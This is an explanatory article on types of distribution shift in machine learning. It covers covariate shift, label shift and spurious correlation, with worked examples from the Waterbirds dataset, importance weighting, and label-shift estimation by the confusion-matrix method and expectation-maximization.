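# Covariate shift, label shift and spurious correlation: how the three types of distribution shift differ and how much they cover

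## Distribution shift and the claim that three types suffice

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a machine-learning model was trained on and the data it is used on. A model trained to read X-rays from one set of hospitals may fail on scans from another, and a face-recognition model may do worse on people who seldom appeared in its training photographs. Researchers often sort shifts into covariate shift, label shift and spurious correlation. Jiang and Teney (2025) wrote in *OOD-Chameleon* (OOD is short for "out of distribution") that these three types and their combinations cover most, if not all, shifts studied in the literature. If they are right, testing a method on mixtures of the three covers nearly every kind of shift the field has studied. Whether they are right depends a good deal on how the terms are defined.

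### The joint distribution and its two factorings

Suppose a program looks at a photograph of a bird and decides whether it shows a waterbird, such as a gull or a mallard, or a landbird. The photograph is the input, X, and the correct answer is the label, Y. A joint distribution over X and Y gives the probability of every possible pair of photograph and label. Training examples come from a source distribution, P(X, Y), and the examples the program is later used on come from a target distribution, Q(X, Y). A distribution shift means that P and Q differ.

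Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built the Waterbirds dataset for this task in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto backgrounds of water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). In the 4,795 training images, they put 95% of the waterbirds on water and 95% of the landbirds on land. Only 56 images show a waterbird on land. The most common combination, landbirds on land, has 3,498 images according to *Change is Hard*, a benchmark study of twelve such datasets by Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023). The 95% split implies about 180 images of landbirds on water and about 1,060 of waterbirds on water.

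| | Land background | Water background | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 3,498 | about 184 | about 3,682 |
| Waterbird | 56 | about 1,057 | about 1,113 |
| Total | 3,554 | 1,241 | 4,795 |

Suppose for a moment that the program sees only the background, so that X has just two values. The probability of a waterbird on water is 1,057 out of 4,795, or 22%. There are two ways to reach that number. One starts from the input: 26% of the pictures have a water background, and 85% of those show a waterbird, and 26% of 85% is 22%. The other starts from the label: 23% of the pictures show waterbirds, 95% of waterbirds have water behind them, and the product is again 22%. In symbols,

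P(X, Y) = P(X) P(Y|X) = P(Y) P(X|Y),

where the bar means "given". P(Y|X) is the chance of each label once the input is known, and P(X|Y) is the distribution of inputs within one label. With whole photographs in place of two backgrounds nobody could write the numbers down, but the identity still holds.

The factorings are useful because they let a researcher identify which part of the joint distribution has changed. Michel (2021), in *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing*, distinguishes the standard types this way. Covariate shift replaces P(X) with Q(X) and keeps P(Y|X). Label shift replaces P(Y) with Q(Y) and keeps P(X|Y). Concept shift keeps P(X) and changes P(Y|X), so the same input has different label probabilities.

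Some restriction of this kind is unavoidable. The textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift*, from Dive into Deep Learning, gives an extreme case in which the inputs stay the same but every label flips, so that what used to count as a cat now counts as a dog. Someone who sees only the new, unlabelled photographs cannot tell this from no shift at all. Each named type of shift is therefore also an assumption that some part of the joint distribution has not changed.

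### Attributes, groups and the worst group

In the bird example, the background is an attribute (A), meaning a property of an example other than its label. All examples with the same label and the same attribute value form a group, so the four inner cells of the table are the four groups.

Groups matter because good average accuracy can hide poor accuracy on one group. Sagawa and colleagues trained a standard image network on Waterbirds by empirical risk minimization (ERM), the usual method of minimizing average error on the training data. The network classified every training image correctly and averaged 97.3% accuracy on test images, but scored only 60.0% on its worst group. Sagawa and colleagues weighted the test average by each group's share of the training set. The 56 waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of that set, and a model can fail on a group that small with little effect on its average.

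The worst-group error is also an upper bound on the model's error under any change in the groups' shares. Suppose the source is a mixture of groups, P = Σ α_g P_g, where P_g is the distribution of examples within group g and α_g is the group's share. Suppose the target mixes the same groups in different shares, Q = Σ β_g P_g. The model's error on the target is then the average of its group errors weighted by β_g, which cannot exceed the largest group error. This bound is guaranteed only if the distribution within each group stays the same. Both the worst-group approach and the claim that three types suffice depend on that assumption.

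An importance weight measures how much more or less likely an example is under the target than under the source: w(x, y) = Q(x, y) / P(x, y). If the target holds the four bird groups in equal parts, every waterbird on land has a weight of about 21 and every landbird on land a weight of about 0.34. Training with these weights makes the source data stand in for the target data, but only for examples that the source can produce, a set known as its support. A bird on snow has probability zero in the training distribution. If such pictures appear in the target, the training set has none to reweight, and their weight is a positive number divided by zero, which Dive into Deep Learning says "should be infinity".

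### The three types and the claim about them

In a covariate shift, the distribution of inputs P(X) changes while P(Y|X) stays the same. For example, a new camera site may send in more forest scenes, but the correct label for any given photograph doesn't change. In a label shift, the label frequencies P(Y) change while P(X|Y) stays the same. Waterbirds may become rarer, for instance, while photographs of them look the same as before and show lakes just as often. A spurious correlation is a dependence between an attribute and the label that holds in the source data but not in the target data, as when a water background helps predict the waterbird label in training but not in use.

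Covariate shift and label shift are defined using only X and Y, by which factor of their joint distribution changes and which stays fixed. Spurious correlation is defined differently, using an attribute that someone has to choose. Much of the overlap between the types comes from this difference in definition.

Jiang and Teney had a practical reason to want a short list of shift types. They trained a program to predict, from a dataset's statistics, which of several training methods would give the lowest worst-group error, and they created its training examples by resampling existing datasets into many mixtures of shifts. By the no-free-lunch theorem, no such program can work for every conceivable shift. In the preprint, *OOD-Chameleon* (2024), they acknowledge this, confine the problem to shifts that are likely in real data, and call the three types the major ones. The claim about coverage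 comes from the version published in 2025 at ICML, a large machine-learning conference.

The phrase "most, if not all" allows for exceptions to the claim without specifying how many. "Studied in the literature" limits the claim to shifts that researchers have worked on, so a kind of shift that causes problems in hospitals every day but has attracted few papers would hardly count against it. The claim needs to include combinations of the three types because datasets seldom show only one. For example, Yang and colleagues mark Waterbirds, the textbook case of a spurious correlation, as also having rare backgrounds and rare labels.

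Jiang and Teney qualify the claim in the paper's discussion of limitations. They acknowledge that covariate shift can take forms other than the one they model, that other types of shift may need extra data curation, and that their tool handles only binary labels and attributes.

The caveat about covariate shift limits the claim the most. Covariate shift is generally defined as any change in P(X) that leaves P(Y|X) unchanged, which includes new cameras, new lighting, and cartoons in place of photographs. Jiang and Teney model only a change in how often an attribute value occurs, such as more forest and less lake. The general definition would make the claim very broad almost automatically, but with their definition the claim is much narrower and has to be checked. Since the caveat allows for other forms of covariate shift, the narrower reading is the fair one.

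### Where the three types come from

Jiang and Teney credit their narrow definitions to Yang and colleagues, whose scheme resembles an earlier one from DeepMind.

Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, start from the idea that a set of attributes, possibly a very large one, describes each example, and that the label is just the attribute one happens to care about. Nature, or a data collector, first picks a combination of attribute values and then produces an image with those values. Wiles and colleagues assume that a shift changes only the picking. The step from attribute values to image stays the same in source and target. Within this picture they define three kinds of shift, always against a target in which all attribute values are equally common and independent of one another:

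- Under spurious correlation, two attributes go together in the source but not in the target. This does the most harm when one of the two is the label.
- Under low-data drift, some value v of an attribute is far rarer in the source than in the target: P(A=v) ≪ Q(A=v).
- Under unseen data shift, some value never occurs in the source at all, P(A=v) = 0, although it does occur in the target.

They describe unseen data shift as a special case of low-data drift, listed separately because it matters in practice. They require the source to contain at least two values of the attribute, so that a model has some chance to learn that the attribute is irrelevant. For example, a model that has seen birds on land and on water might learn that backgrounds do not matter and so recognize birds on snow, while a model that has seen birds only on land has no evidence that the background is irrelevant.

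The later coverage claim closely resembles a sentence that Wiles and colleagues write about one label and one other attribute, "The composition of these terms describes any distribution shift for these two variables." The terms are P(A), which low-data drift and unseen data shift control, and P(Y|A), which spurious correlation controls. The statement is mathematically sound because P(Y, A) = P(A) P(Y|A), so any change in the joint distribution must change at least one of the two terms. But it leaves out the image, which is harmless only if the step from attributes to image really is constant. The names also fit the terms loosely. If bird type and background are independent and waterbirds merely become rarer, P(A) stays the same and the whole change falls in P(Y|A), the term assigned to spurious correlation, even though bird type and background remain uncorrelated. One could call this low-data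 drift by treating the label as another attribute, but the decomposition does not use the term that way, so the scheme has no clear category for a change in label frequencies alone.

Yang and colleagues gave it one. They split the input into core features x_core, which reliably indicate the label (the bird itself), and attributes a, which do not (the background). Bayes' rule then breaks the probability of a label into three factors:

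P(y|x) = [P(x_core|y) / P(x_core)] · [P(a|y, x_core) / P(a|x_core)] · P(y).

The first factor is the evidence from the bird, which is assumed to stay the same. The second is what the background adds, and the third is how common the label is to begin with. The Waterbirds counts illustrate the last two. If the bird is hidden, the first factor equals 1. A water background appears in 95% of waterbird pictures and 26% of all pictures, so the second factor is about 3.7. Multiplying this by the 23% of pictures that show waterbirds gives the earlier figure of 85%. A model trained on these data can therefore use the background to predict the label.

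Yang and colleagues derive four basic types from the second and third factors. In spurious correlation, an attribute is much more probable given a certain label than it is overall. In attribute imbalance, one attribute value is much more common than another within the same label. In class imbalance, one label is much more common than another. In attribute generalization, some attribute values have zero probability in the source and positive probability in the target. They present these types as the units that make up the more complicated shifts in real data, and they do not say that the list is complete.

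Jiang and Teney keep three of the four and rename two.

| Skew in the source data | Wiles and colleagues | Yang and colleagues | Jiang and Teney |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute and label go together | Spurious correlation | Spurious correlation | Spurious correlation |
| Some attribute values are rare | Low-data drift | Attribute imbalance | Covariate shift |
| Some labels are rare | No separate name | Class imbalance | Label shift |
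| Some attribute values are missing | Unseen data shift | Attribute generalization | No counterpart |

The names covariate shift and label shift come from an older statistical literature, where they apply to any pair of source and target. Here they describe imbalances in the source relative to a target that all three teams assume is balanced. Jiang and Teney give a related reason for using worst-group error, which is that it does not depend on the proportions in the target, so only the imbalances in the training data need attention.

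The omission of attribute generalization is harder to overlook. Yang and colleagues call it "harder but more ubiquitous in real data", and Wiles and colleagues had singled out their version of it for its real-world importance. The restriction to two-valued attributes partly explains the omission. If one of an attribute's two values is missing from the source, only one value is left, and the condition set by Wiles and colleagues fails. Their kind of unseen data shift therefore needs an attribute with at least three values, which a two-by-two table of groups cannot express.

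### What the claim takes for granted

Inside such a table, it is easy to see why three types might be enough. Four group shares that add up to 100% leave three numbers free to vary. The open question is how many real shifts fit the table, and for that the data have to satisfy

Q(X, Y, A) = Q(Y, A) P(X | Y, A),

together with some conditions that the formula leaves unspoken.

First, a shift is allowed to change only the proportions of the groups. The literature calls this a subpopulation shift, and it excludes any change in what the labels mean. Waterbirds, for example, labels the Pacific loon as a waterbird. If the people labelling the target data counted loons as landbirds, the same photograph would need a different label, which no change in proportions could produce. Real labels do change like this, and Dive into Deep Learning mentions diagnostic criteria for mental illness, job titles,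 and the names for soft drinks across the United States.

The factor P(X | Y, A) carries no Q, so the images within each group must also have the same distribution in the source and the target. Waterbirds on water, for example, have to be the same sort of pictures in both. A foggier lens breaks this condition, and so does a much subtler change in the mix of species. Waterbirds include gulls, pelicans, puffins and mallards, so if the source had mostly gulls and the target has mostly puffins, the images in the group have changed even though its share of the data has not.

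Every group in the target must also occur in the source. Otherwise some importance weights are infinite, and a researcher who builds the shift by resampling has no images of the missing groups to draw from. Waterbirds narrowly meets this condition because it has 56 images of waterbirds on land.

Finally, the three types suffice only if one attribute is enough. The frameworks of Wiles and colleagues and of Yang and colleagues allow many attributes, although Wiles and colleagues pick only one besides the label for each dataset in their experiments. Adding attributes is the natural repair when the distribution within a group changes. If the mix of species has shifted, making species an attribute turns the change into one of proportions between groups. If a lens is foggy, the camera can be recorded as an attribute. But if that camera appears only in the target data, its attribute value is missing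 from the training data, so the repair satisfies one condition by violating another. Even when every value occurs in training, the number of groups grows quickly. In a supplementary experiment on photographs of celebrities, Sagawa and colleagues used five yes-or-no attributes and a two-valued label, which divided 162,770 training images into 64 groups. Waterbirds has only 4,795 training images, so a few more attributes would leave some groups with none.

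## Covariate shift

In symbols, the strict definition of covariate shift ("covariate" is a statistician's word for an input) is

Q(X) ≠ P(X), but Q(Y|X) = P(Y|X).

The target distribution is then Q(x, y) = Q(x) P(y|x). In the opening chapter of *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning*, edited by Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues, Storkey gives the example of predicting from people's recent smoking habits whether they will have lung cancer in five years. A public smoking ban changes how many people smoke heavily, and so changes P(X), but the risk for someone with given habits, P(Y|X), stays the same. Storkey sets aside passive smoking and confounding factors, either of which could make P(Y|X) change too.

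If a model estimates P(Y|X) correctly for every input, covariate shift gives no reason to change its predictions. Its average error may still rise, because the target distribution may contain a larger share of inputs whose labels are hard to predict. Correcting for the shift matters when the model's estimate of P(Y|X) is wrong for some inputs.

### Surveys and selected samples

Researchers usually trace the term to *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (Shimodaira, 2000). Shimodaira had in mind sample surveys and designed experiments, where the observed inputs follow a different distribution from those in the whole population. If the model is too simple to represent the true relationship, with enough data it is best to weight each observation by the population density of its input divided by the sample density, but equal weights are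 best if the model can represent it.

Kanamori and Shimodaira illustrate this in a later chapter of the volume edited by Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues. They fit a straight line to data from a cubic curve, y = −x + x³ plus noise. Source inputs have mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.5, while target inputs have mean 0 and standard deviation 0.3. The curve is the same for both, but the best line has a slope of 0.5 for the source and −0.73 for the target. In their simulation, an unweighted fit to 100 source points gave the wrong line for the target, while a weighted fit to the same points came close to the line fitted to fresh target data.

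Storkey doubts that this calls for a special theory of covariate shift. A more flexible model would fit the cubic curve everywhere and leave nothing to correct, so on this view weighting mostly saves computation by letting a simple model fit mainly the region that matters. Shimodaira's result for correct models is consistent with this in principle, but Kanamori and Shimodaira reply, in effect, that models in practice are always somewhat wrong.

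Economists have studied a closely related problem, sample selection bias, since the 1970s. People who answer surveys have often selected themselves, so they are not a random sample of the population. Zadrozny (2004), in *Learning and Evaluating Classifiers under Sample Selection Bias*, brought the problem to machine learning by adding a third variable, s, to each example's input x and label y. It equals 1 if the example enters the training set and 0 otherwise. When selection depends only on the input, so that P(s=1|x, y) = P(s=1|x), the distribution of labels for any given input is unchanged and the result is a covariate shift.

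That condition is demanding because the input has to include every variable that affects selection. In a study of a treatment's side effects, for example, it must include everything the doctors considered when deciding whom to treat, even facts that are not directly related to side effects.

The harm from covariate shift can depend on the learning method. Zadrozny tested four methods on Adult, a dataset of census records, after making people under 30 nine times as likely to enter the training set as older people. For logistic regression, the harm from the biased sample shrank as the training set grew. For a support vector machine, which looks for a boundary with a wide margin between the classes, the harm stayed steady. The error rate of naive Bayes, which crudely assumes that features are independent within each label, rose with more biased data. The decision-tree program C4.5 did well,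 although Zadrozny had predicted that selection would affect it.

### Deriving the importance weights

Let h be a model and let ℓ(h(x), y) be its loss on one example, such as 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The risk is the expected loss. For inputs that take separate values, the risk on the target is

R_Q(h) = Σ Q(x, y) ℓ(h(x), y)

= Σ Q(x) Q(y|x) ℓ(h(x), y)

= Σ Q(x) P(y|x) ℓ(h(x), y)

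= Σ P(x) P(y|x) · [Q(x)/P(x)] · ℓ(h(x), y),

where each sum runs over all pairs of x and y. The second line only factors the joint distribution. The third uses the covariate-shift assumption to replace Q(y|x) with P(y|x), and the fourth multiplies and divides by P(x). The result is an average over the source distribution in which each loss has the weight w(x) = Q(x)/P(x). For continuous inputs, integrals and densities take the place of sums and probabilities.

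An importance weight generally depends on both the input and the label. Under covariate shift the label part cancels, so a researcher can estimate the weights from unlabelled target inputs. *Stratified Learning* (2021) describes two families of methods for doing this. Some estimate the source and target densities separately and divide, and others estimate the ratio directly.

For example, suppose the bird program that uses only backgrounds labels every image with water "waterbird" and every image with land "landbird". It gets about 184 landbirds and 56 waterbirds wrong on the training images, an error rate of 5.0%. Now suppose that half the target images have a water background, up from 26% in training, while the chance of a waterbird given each background stays the same. Water images then get a weight of 1.93 and land images 0.67. The weighted training error is 8.2%, which is exactly the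 program's error on the target, and calculating it requires no target labels.

For a selected sample, the weight is P(s=1)/P(s=1|x), so in Zadrozny's census experiment each older person would count nine times as much as each younger one. The same identity applies when people change their features in response to a model's decisions, a case that *Model Transferability With Responsive Decision Subjects* (2021) analyzes.

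### Missing inputs and large weights

The last line of the derivation divides by P(x), so the source must cover the target's support. If night-time pictures make up 30% of the target and none of the source, the weighted average leaves out their losses, even if the model gets every one of them wrong.

Ben-David gives an extreme case in the volume edited by Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues. The inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and the hundredth decimal digit determines the label. The source contains only numbers with label 1, and the target only numbers with label 0. A model that always predicts 1 is right on every source input and wrong on every target input. This is still covariate shift, because the rule linking numbers to labels is the same in both.

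Even when the source covers every input in the target, rare inputs can make the estimate unstable. Suppose night pictures make up 1% of the source and half of the target. Each night picture gets a weight of 50, and every other picture gets about 0.5. A training set of 1,000 pictures would contain about ten night pictures, with half of the total weight. One more mistake among them raises the estimated target error by five percentage points. A common rule of thumb is to divide the sample size by the average squared weight, which is about 25 here. By that rule, the 1,000 weighted pictures give an estimate about as precise as one from roughly 40 pictures drawn from the target itself.

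*Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, by Cortes, Mansour and Mohri, proves learning guarantees for weights that have no upper limit, provided that the average squared weight is finite. This condition can fail in ordinary cases. In the cubic example, no weight exceeds about 3.6, because the source inputs are more widely spread than the target inputs. Swapping the source and target makes the weights grow without limit and their average square infinite.

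A common compromise is to raise each weight to a power λ between 0 and 1. At λ = 0 all weights are equal, and at λ = 1 they are the full ratios. According to *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024), full weights give an unbiased but numerically unstable estimate, while flattened weights give a more robust but biased one. Kanamori and Shimodaira's criterion for balancing the two gave λ = 0.56 in the cubic example. This is easier when the weights are known, but in practice they seldom are. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) notes that much existing work assumes either that the weights are bounded or that they are known exactly.

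### When a change in attribute frequencies is a covariate shift

Jiang and Teney measure covariate shift in their narrow sense by the share of training data that has one of the two attribute values, where 0.5 means no shift. This measure does not involve P(Y|X), so it does not show whether a shift also meets the strict definition. Authors do not always say which sense of the term they mean.

Suppose that only the attribute's frequencies change, and that examples with a given attribute value keep the same mix of inputs and labels:

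Q(X, Y|A) = P(X, Y|A).

Jiang and Teney's constructed datasets satisfy this when their measures of label shift and spurious correlation both stay at 0.5, because label and attribute are then independent. It follows that P(Y|X, A) stays fixed. But the model sees only X, and for a given input x

P(Y=1|x) = Σ P(Y=1|x, a) P(a|x),

where the sum runs over the attribute values a. The first factor is fixed, but P(a|x), the chance of each attribute value among examples with input x, can change along with the attribute's frequencies.

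If the input x determines the attribute a, P(a|x) is 1 for that value and 0 for all others, both before and after the shift. P(Y|X) therefore stays the same, and the change in frequencies is a covariate shift in the strict sense. This is also true if the attribute gives no further information about the label once x is known. Otherwise, P(Y|X) can change.

Take patients whose medical records look identical, and suppose that nobody recorded whether they smoke. Let the chance of heart disease be 0.8 for the smokers among them and 0.2 for the others. If half of these patients smoke in the source, then

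P(Y=1|x) = 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.50.

If 90% of them smoke in the target,

Q(Y=1|x) = 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74.

Although the risks for smokers and non-smokers are unchanged, the same record now needs a different prediction. Importance weighting on the record cannot fix this. If such records are equally common in source and target, their weight is 1 and the weighted model still predicts 0.50. The correct weights would be 1.48 for patients with heart disease and 0.52 for those without, but nobody can work those out from unlabelled records.

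Photographs usually show their backgrounds, so in image benchmarks the narrow kind of covariate shift is mostly a special case of the strict kind. This holds less reliably for medical records and survey answers, which contain only what someone chose to write down. When an image determines its label, a spurious correlation can also formally be a covariate shift.

The covariate-shift assumption can hold for a model's inputs but fail for the features the model computes from them. A network that compresses photographs into a few features may discard the background, and P(Y|features) can then change even though P(Y|X) does not. Ben-David notes that methods that look for features on which source and target appear alike may lose the covariate-shift property that the original inputs had. *Weighted Risk Invariance* (2024) treats the assumption as one about particular features. In its example, the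 proportion of smokers differs between hospitals while the relationship between smoking and the outcome stays the same, and the rest of the patients' data need not meet this condition.

### Covariate shift over unobserved variables

The smoking example follows a case in *Robustness to Spurious Correlations via Human Annotations* (Srivastava, Hashimoto and Liang, 2020). A model trained on the general population learns that obesity predicts heart disease. A drug rehabilitation facility with many former smokers then uses the model. Smokers are often underweight and have a high risk of heart disease, so low body weight no longer indicates low risk. P(Y|X) has changed, so the ordinary covariate-shift assumption fails.

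Srivastava and colleagues restore the assumption by enlarging the input. If c stands for the unmeasured variables, here smoking, they require

P(Y|X, c) = Q(Y|X, c).

This is covariate shift over the pair (X, c). The requirement holds if, given X and c, the label does not depend on whether the patient belongs to the source or the target. It defines a suitable c but does not guarantee that one exists or provide a way to find it.

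They find it by asking annotators, who see a training example with its label and give additional reasons why those features might lead to that label. For instance, an annotator might suggest that an underweight patient with heart disease may be a smoker. The annotations define subpopulations, and training minimizes the worst average loss over all subpopulations above a certain size. The trained model uses only X, so it doesn't need annotations for new patients.

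Letting the subpopulations depend only on X and c keeps the method from becoming too pessimistic. If they could also depend freely on the label, the worst one would consist of the examples the model gets wrong. Srivastava and colleagues report improvements of 5–10% in recognizing digits whose rotation varied, and of 1.5–5% in an analysis of New York police stops where location was the confounding variable. These gains depend on annotators thinking of the variables that later shift.

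### Different causes and different remedies

A covariate shift can come from a change in how people live, such as one caused by a smoking ban, or from a survey's sampling scheme, which changes only who gets into the data. Butler, Riley and colleagues (2026) show in *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* that even in a simple setting, the same covariate shift could come from several different causal scenarios. The statistical definition treats all inputs alike, whether they cause the label, result from it, or are related to it only through a common cause.

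The cause of a change in the inputs determines whether P(Y|X) can be expected to stay fixed. If age affects the risk of a disease and a hospital starts to receive older patients, a model that predicts risk from age can keep its estimate for each age. If the inputs are symptoms and the disease becomes more common, the distribution of symptoms also changes, but the same symptoms may now indicate a higher probability of disease. P(X) changes in both cases, so a change in the inputs alone is not enough to tell them apart.

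Butler and colleagues open with a fictional hospital whose sepsis model fails at a second site. The input distributions differ, so the investigators try importance weighting, with little success. The hospitals use different monitoring equipment, which gives different readings for the same patient, so the right remedy is to calibrate the measurements. This is not a covariate shift by the strict definition, because the relationship between readings and sepsis has changed, but the investigators could not have learned that from the unlabelled readings.

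The cause of the shift in their dementia example is closer to that in the hidden-smoker case. A model uses prescriptions of donepezil, a drug for Alzheimer's symptoms, to predict whether a patient will have severe dementia in two years. A prescription is strong evidence that severe dementia is near at a clinic that prescribes the drug only for advanced symptoms, but much weaker evidence at one that prescribes it at the earliest signs. Weighting patients by how often they receive the drug would not correct the risk the model predicts from a prescription.

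Importance weighting is therefore a sensible remedy when the inputs include whatever changed and the source covers the target. When an unrecorded variable has changed, a hospital does better to start recording it or to train for a range of plausible mixes, as Srivastava and colleagues do. A few labels from the target can help distinguish these situations. In the smoking example, the source model would predict 25 cases of heart disease among 50 target patients with the record, but about 37 would have the disease, a difference of more than three standard errors.

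## Label shift

Label shift reverses the roles that input and label have in covariate shift. In symbols,

Q(Y) ≠ P(Y), but Q(X|Y) = P(X|Y),

so the target distribution is Q(x, y) = Q(y) P(x|y). Many authors call this prior probability shift, where "prior" means the probability of a label before anyone has looked at the input.

*Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) gives the example of a hospital that trains a pneumonia model in August on the past year's chest X-rays, of which 0.1% show pneumonia. In January the model predicts pneumonia for 5% of patients. This is label shift if an outbreak has made pneumonia more common but an infected lung looks the same on an X-ray as before. The true rate is probably above 5%, because the model still treats pneumonia as rare whenever an X-ray is ambiguous.

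### When the label causes the input

*On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012) explains why P(X|Y) might stay fixed when P(Y) changes. It distinguishes causal prediction, where the input causes the label, from anticausal prediction, where the label causes the input. Reading handwritten digits is anticausal because the writer's intention to write a 7 leads to the hand movements that produce the image. Diagnosis is often anticausal too, since diseases cause symptoms.

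Schölkopf and colleagues assume that the mechanism turning causes into effects is independent of how often each cause occurs, so a change in one is no reason to expect a change in the other. When the label is the cause, the mechanism is P(X|Y), which should stay the same when P(Y) changes. P(Y|X) depends on both P(X|Y) and P(Y), so it will generally change. When the input is the cause, the mechanism is P(Y|X), which should stay the same when P(X) changes, and the result is covariate shift.

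This reasoning leaves out variables that affect both the input and the label. Lipton and colleagues warn that neither label shift nor covariate shift holds when such a variable is unobserved. Age could be such a variable if it affects both the risk of pneumonia and how a healthy lung looks.

Label shift can also come from the way researchers collect data, regardless of whether the label causes the input or the input causes the label. In a case-control study, for example, they might deliberately recruit equal numbers of people with and without a disease. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, use this example and point out that the researchers must choose participants only by their label. This condition is the counterpart of Zadrozny's for covariate shift, under which selection depends only on the input.

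### Correcting a prediction

Under covariate shift, a model with the right P(Y|X) needs no adjustment. Under label shift it usually does. Bayes' rule gives

P(y|x) = P(x|y) P(y) / P(x),

Q(y|x) = P(x|y) Q(y) / Q(x),

where the second line uses the assumption that Q(x|y) = P(x|y). Dividing the second line by the first removes P(x|y) and leaves

Q(y|x) = P(y|x) · [Q(y)/P(y)] · [P(x)/Q(x)].

The last factor is the same for every label, so it cancels when there are two labels and one takes the odds:

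Q(1|x)/Q(0|x) = [P(1|x)/P(0|x)] · [Q(1)/Q(0)] / [P(1)/P(0)].

The new odds are the old odds times the ratio of the new prior odds to the old prior odds. Suppose the prevalence of a disease rises from 10% to 30%. The prior odds rise from 1/9 to 3/7, a factor of 27/7, or about 3.86. A patient with a predicted probability of 0.50 had odds of 1 and now has odds of about 3.86, or a probability of about 0.79. Any patient whose old prediction was above roughly 0.21 is now more likely than not to have the disease.

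Since every patient's odds grow by the same factor, the ranking of patients by risk doesn't change, and neither do predictions of exactly 0 or 1. If the input fully determines the label, a label shift is therefore also a covariate shift, and a perfect model needs no correction.

Saerens and colleagues tried the correction on artificial data with two classes. They trained a neural network on equal numbers of examples from each and tested it on sets where one class made up between 10% and 90% of the examples. When that class made up 10%, correcting for the true frequencies raised accuracy from 90.1% to 94.0%. At 40%, close to the training mix, the gain was only 0.2 percentage points.

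### Estimating the new frequencies from predictions

A hospital in the middle of an outbreak seldom knows the new prevalence. The obvious estimate is the share of patients whom the model flags as sick, but Moreo (2025), in *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction*, notes that this count is biased under label shift. Suppose that a model flags 70% of sick patients and 5% of healthy ones. At a prevalence of 30% it flags

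0.70 × 30% + 0.05 × 70% = 24.5%

of all patients, which is too low.

The confusion-matrix method works backwards from that figure. A confusion matrix records how often examples with each true label receive each prediction. Under label shift these rates carry over to the target, because the model sees only X and the distribution of X within each label is the same. The hospital can therefore measure the 70% and the 5% on labelled source data and solve for the prevalence:

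(24.5% − 5%) / (70% − 5%) = 30%.

With more labels, this becomes a system of linear equations. Lipton and colleagues split the source data in two, train the model on one half and measure the confusion matrix on the other. They then apply the model to unlabelled target inputs, solve for the weights w(y) = Q(y)/P(y) and retrain the model with these weights. Epidemiologists had used the same basic estimator since the 1960s. Lipton and colleagues proved error bounds for it and showed that it works with modern image classifiers.

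The method requires that label shift holds, that every label in the target occurs in the source, and that the confusion matrix is invertible. With two labels, the matrix is invertible if the model flags sick and healthy patients at different rates. The model may otherwise be biased or inaccurate, but a poor model makes the estimate less precise. If it flags 52% of the sick and 48% of the healthy, the last step divides by 0.04, so a sampling error of one percentage point in the share of flagged patients becomes an error of 25 points in the prevalence. Estimates can also be negative. If the model that flags 70% of the sick and 5% of the healthy flags only 4% of a sample, the formula gives −1.5%. Lipton and colleagues set negative weights to zero.

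Saerens and colleagues use the predicted probabilities themselves, in a procedure called expectation-maximization (EM). It starts from the source frequencies and repeats two steps:

1. Correct every prediction on the target data with the formula above, using the current estimate of the label frequencies.
2. Average the corrected predictions, and take the result as the new estimate.

In the hospital example, with a source prevalence of 10%, a flagged patient has a 61% chance of being sick and an unflagged one 3.4%. Averaging these probabilities over the target patients gives a first prevalence estimate of 17.5%. Correcting the probabilities for that estimate and averaging again gives 23.1%. Further rounds give 26.3% and 28.1%, and the estimates converge on 30%. Each round raises the likelihood of the target inputs, which is their probability given the estimated label frequencies.

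The two methods agree here because the model has only two possible outputs. EM was more accurate on the artificial data of Saerens and colleagues, where the network gave graded probabilities. When the true frequency was 10%, EM estimated 14.7% on average, while the confusion matrix method estimated 18.1%.

*A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (Garg, Wu and colleagues, 2020) explains the difference. The confusion-matrix method is roughly EM applied to coarse predictions, so it discards the difference between a prediction of 0.51 and one of 0.99. In experiments on synthetic data and two standard image datasets, keeping that information cut the mean squared error by a factor of two to ten. The paper also notes that the likelihood has no false peaks where EM could get stuck, a problem that Saerens and colleagues had thought possible.

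However, EM needs calibrated predictions. A model is calibrated on the source if, for example, 70% of the source examples it gives a 0.7 probability of having a label do have it. Garg and colleagues proved that the estimate converges to the truth if the model is calibrated and its confusion matrix is invertible. They also give a two-class example in which the estimate from an uncalibrated model never converges to the truth. In one version of this example, the classes are equally common in the source and split 70/30 in the target, and the model is right 80% of the time but always reports 95% confidence. EM then converges to 63% for the larger class instead of 70%, however much target data it receives.

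Neural networks are often overconfident. Garg and colleagues recount that EM did worse than the confusion-matrix method when it used raw network outputs, but clearly better when the outputs were recalibrated. Simulations in *Estimating prevalence with precision and accuracy* (2025) also show several estimators becoming less accurate as calibration worsens. EM with recalibration was long the leading method. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) reports a new method that consistently outperforms it on the digit images of MNIST and the small photographs of CIFAR-10. All these comparisons use data constructed so that label shift holds.

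### Class imbalance

Class imbalance means that some labels are much rarer than others in one dataset. Label shift is a relation between two distributions, so detecting it requires more than a training set.

| Sick patients in source | Sick patients in target | Imbalanced source? | Label shift? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | Yes | No |
| 10% | 30% | Yes | Yes |
| 50% | 10% | No | Yes |

In the case-control study in the last row, balancing the data creates the shift. Lipton and colleagues still recommend a balanced training set when you can choose one and know nothing about the target, because it keeps the weights from becoming very large. The predictions then need correcting when the model is used.

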